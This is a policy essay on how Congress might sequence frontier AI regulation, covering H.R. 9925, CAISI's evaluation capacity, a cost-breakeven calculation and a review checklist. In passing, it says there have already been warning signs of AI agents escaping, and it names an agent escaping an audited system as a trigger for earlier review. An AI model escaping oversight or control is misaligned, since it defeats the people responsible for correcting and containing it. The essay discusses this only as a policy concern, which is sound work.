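Starting with evidence makes sense because officials do not yet know how to write good limits. EPA lost its asbestos rule in court after ten years of work, and the $100 million threshold in California's bill would have missed the model DeepSeek released three months after the veto. A trigger rule lets Congress commit now while leaving time to develop the test. H.R. 9925 largely follows this order but gives the Secretary emergency power instead of using a trigger.

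The case for starting with limits is that harm could occur before regulators learn how to prevent it, as it could with a pathogen that spreads between people. If the limits prove too strict, officials can loosen them, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* follows this order and calls for hazard levels within six months.

Limits still depend on the regulator's capacity to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The framework would therefore guarantee an evaluation before release only when CAISI finished on time.

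Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and a team needs six weeks to evaluate one. Each team could finish eight or nine a year, so CAISI would need four teams. With two, about 13 models a year would be released untested. Making developers wait for an evaluation would prevent that, but the staff shortage would delay safe models. The institute suggests that the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. That would probably be faster in 2027, though it concentrates the work in an agency that a president can redirect.

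### The estimates that separate them

Starting with limits is worth the extra cost if this is true:

yearly chance of disaster × size of disaster × extra share of it that early limits prevent > extra yearly cost of early limits

Suppose early limits cost $5 billion a year more than the evidence-first plan, through delayed products and extra staff. Suppose also that they would prevent 30% of a $1 trillion disaster, while reporting and audits would prevent 10%. The early limits then break even if the chance of the disaster is 5 ÷ (1,000 × 0.2), or 2.5% a year. Some well-informed people think the chance is higher than that, and many think it is far lower.

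Changing any of the other numbers can matter as much.

- If the limits are badly written and prevent only 12%, the breakeven chance rises to 25% a year.
- If a near miss usually comes first, as in July, the evidence-first plan might prevent 25%, and the breakeven chance is 10%.
- If the disaster would cost $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the breakeven chance is 25%.
- If it would cost $10 trillion, the breakeven chance is 0.25%.

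The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies roughly a 3% yearly chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. That is far below 25%, so the risk of harms that size is a reason to start with evidence. The case for starting with limits depends on much larger disasters, for which the forecasts are least reliable.

A long wait for working triggers makes the choice matter more, because the country is exposed for longer. A longer wait favours adopting the limits early if most of their cost comes at the start, but it does not by itself favour either plan if they cost the same every year.

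Congress can also use different orders for different dangers. There have already been warning signs of agents escaping, and better monitoring is useful on any forecast. But AI could help someone make a pathogen without any earlier warning signs, and publishing a model's parameters can't be undone. A narrow early limit on publishing parameters, with evidence first for nearly everything else, would avoid most of the drawbacks of the limits-first plan. It would still block some useful research, and it would help less if a foreign developer published an equally capable model.

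### A checklist for judging a sequence

These questions apply to any of the proposals, and the last column shows how H.R. 9925 would answer them.

| Question | A good answer | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| What would change the order? | A named measurement, such as a failed test by an outside assessor | The Secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who reviews the order? | A body that does not run the programme, reporting to Congress | GAO reports every year, but only on the private assessors |
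| When? | A fixed date, and after any serious incident | Minimum rules for frameworks yearly; thresholds every two years |
| What happens if officials miss a deadline? | A default that the law states in advance | Mostly nothing |
| When do states regain their powers? | On a set date, or if the federal system is not working | Never, without a new law |

The legislature could reasonably hold its first review in early 2028. By then California would have published two annual summaries of incidents, New York's law would have been in effect for a year, and the first federal summary, which H.R. 9925 requires by January 1, 2028, would be available. A second review could follow in 2029, after the presidential election. Any of three developments should prompt an earlier review: an agent escaping from a system that had passed an audit, strong evidence that a model helped someone make a weapon, or the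 release of a foreign open-weight model with an ability that American rules restrict.

Unread reports are the earliest sign that a sequence is failing. H.R. 9925 requires a new Under Secretary to review every developer's report, but a single line among the definitions creates the post, according to another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, while the July bill provides only a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. Congress should ask each year how many reports arrived, how long officials took to respond and how many led to a question or an inspection. If reports keep arriving and officials don't act on them, Congress should fund staff before adding more reporting duties.

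Thresholds that cover no one are easier to spot, because the bill would publish a list of registered large developers. The list may be short simply because few companies build frontier models. The warning sign is a model that scores high on tests of dangerous abilities but whose developer is not on the list. Officials would have to test some models below the threshold to find one.

The bill fixes one definition too firmly. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of more efficient training methods, but may only raise them, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower the computing threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2027 would take a quarter of that in 2029, and only another act of Congress could bring it back under the law. The sponsors have to reintroduce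 the bill in January, and by changing a few words they could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it.
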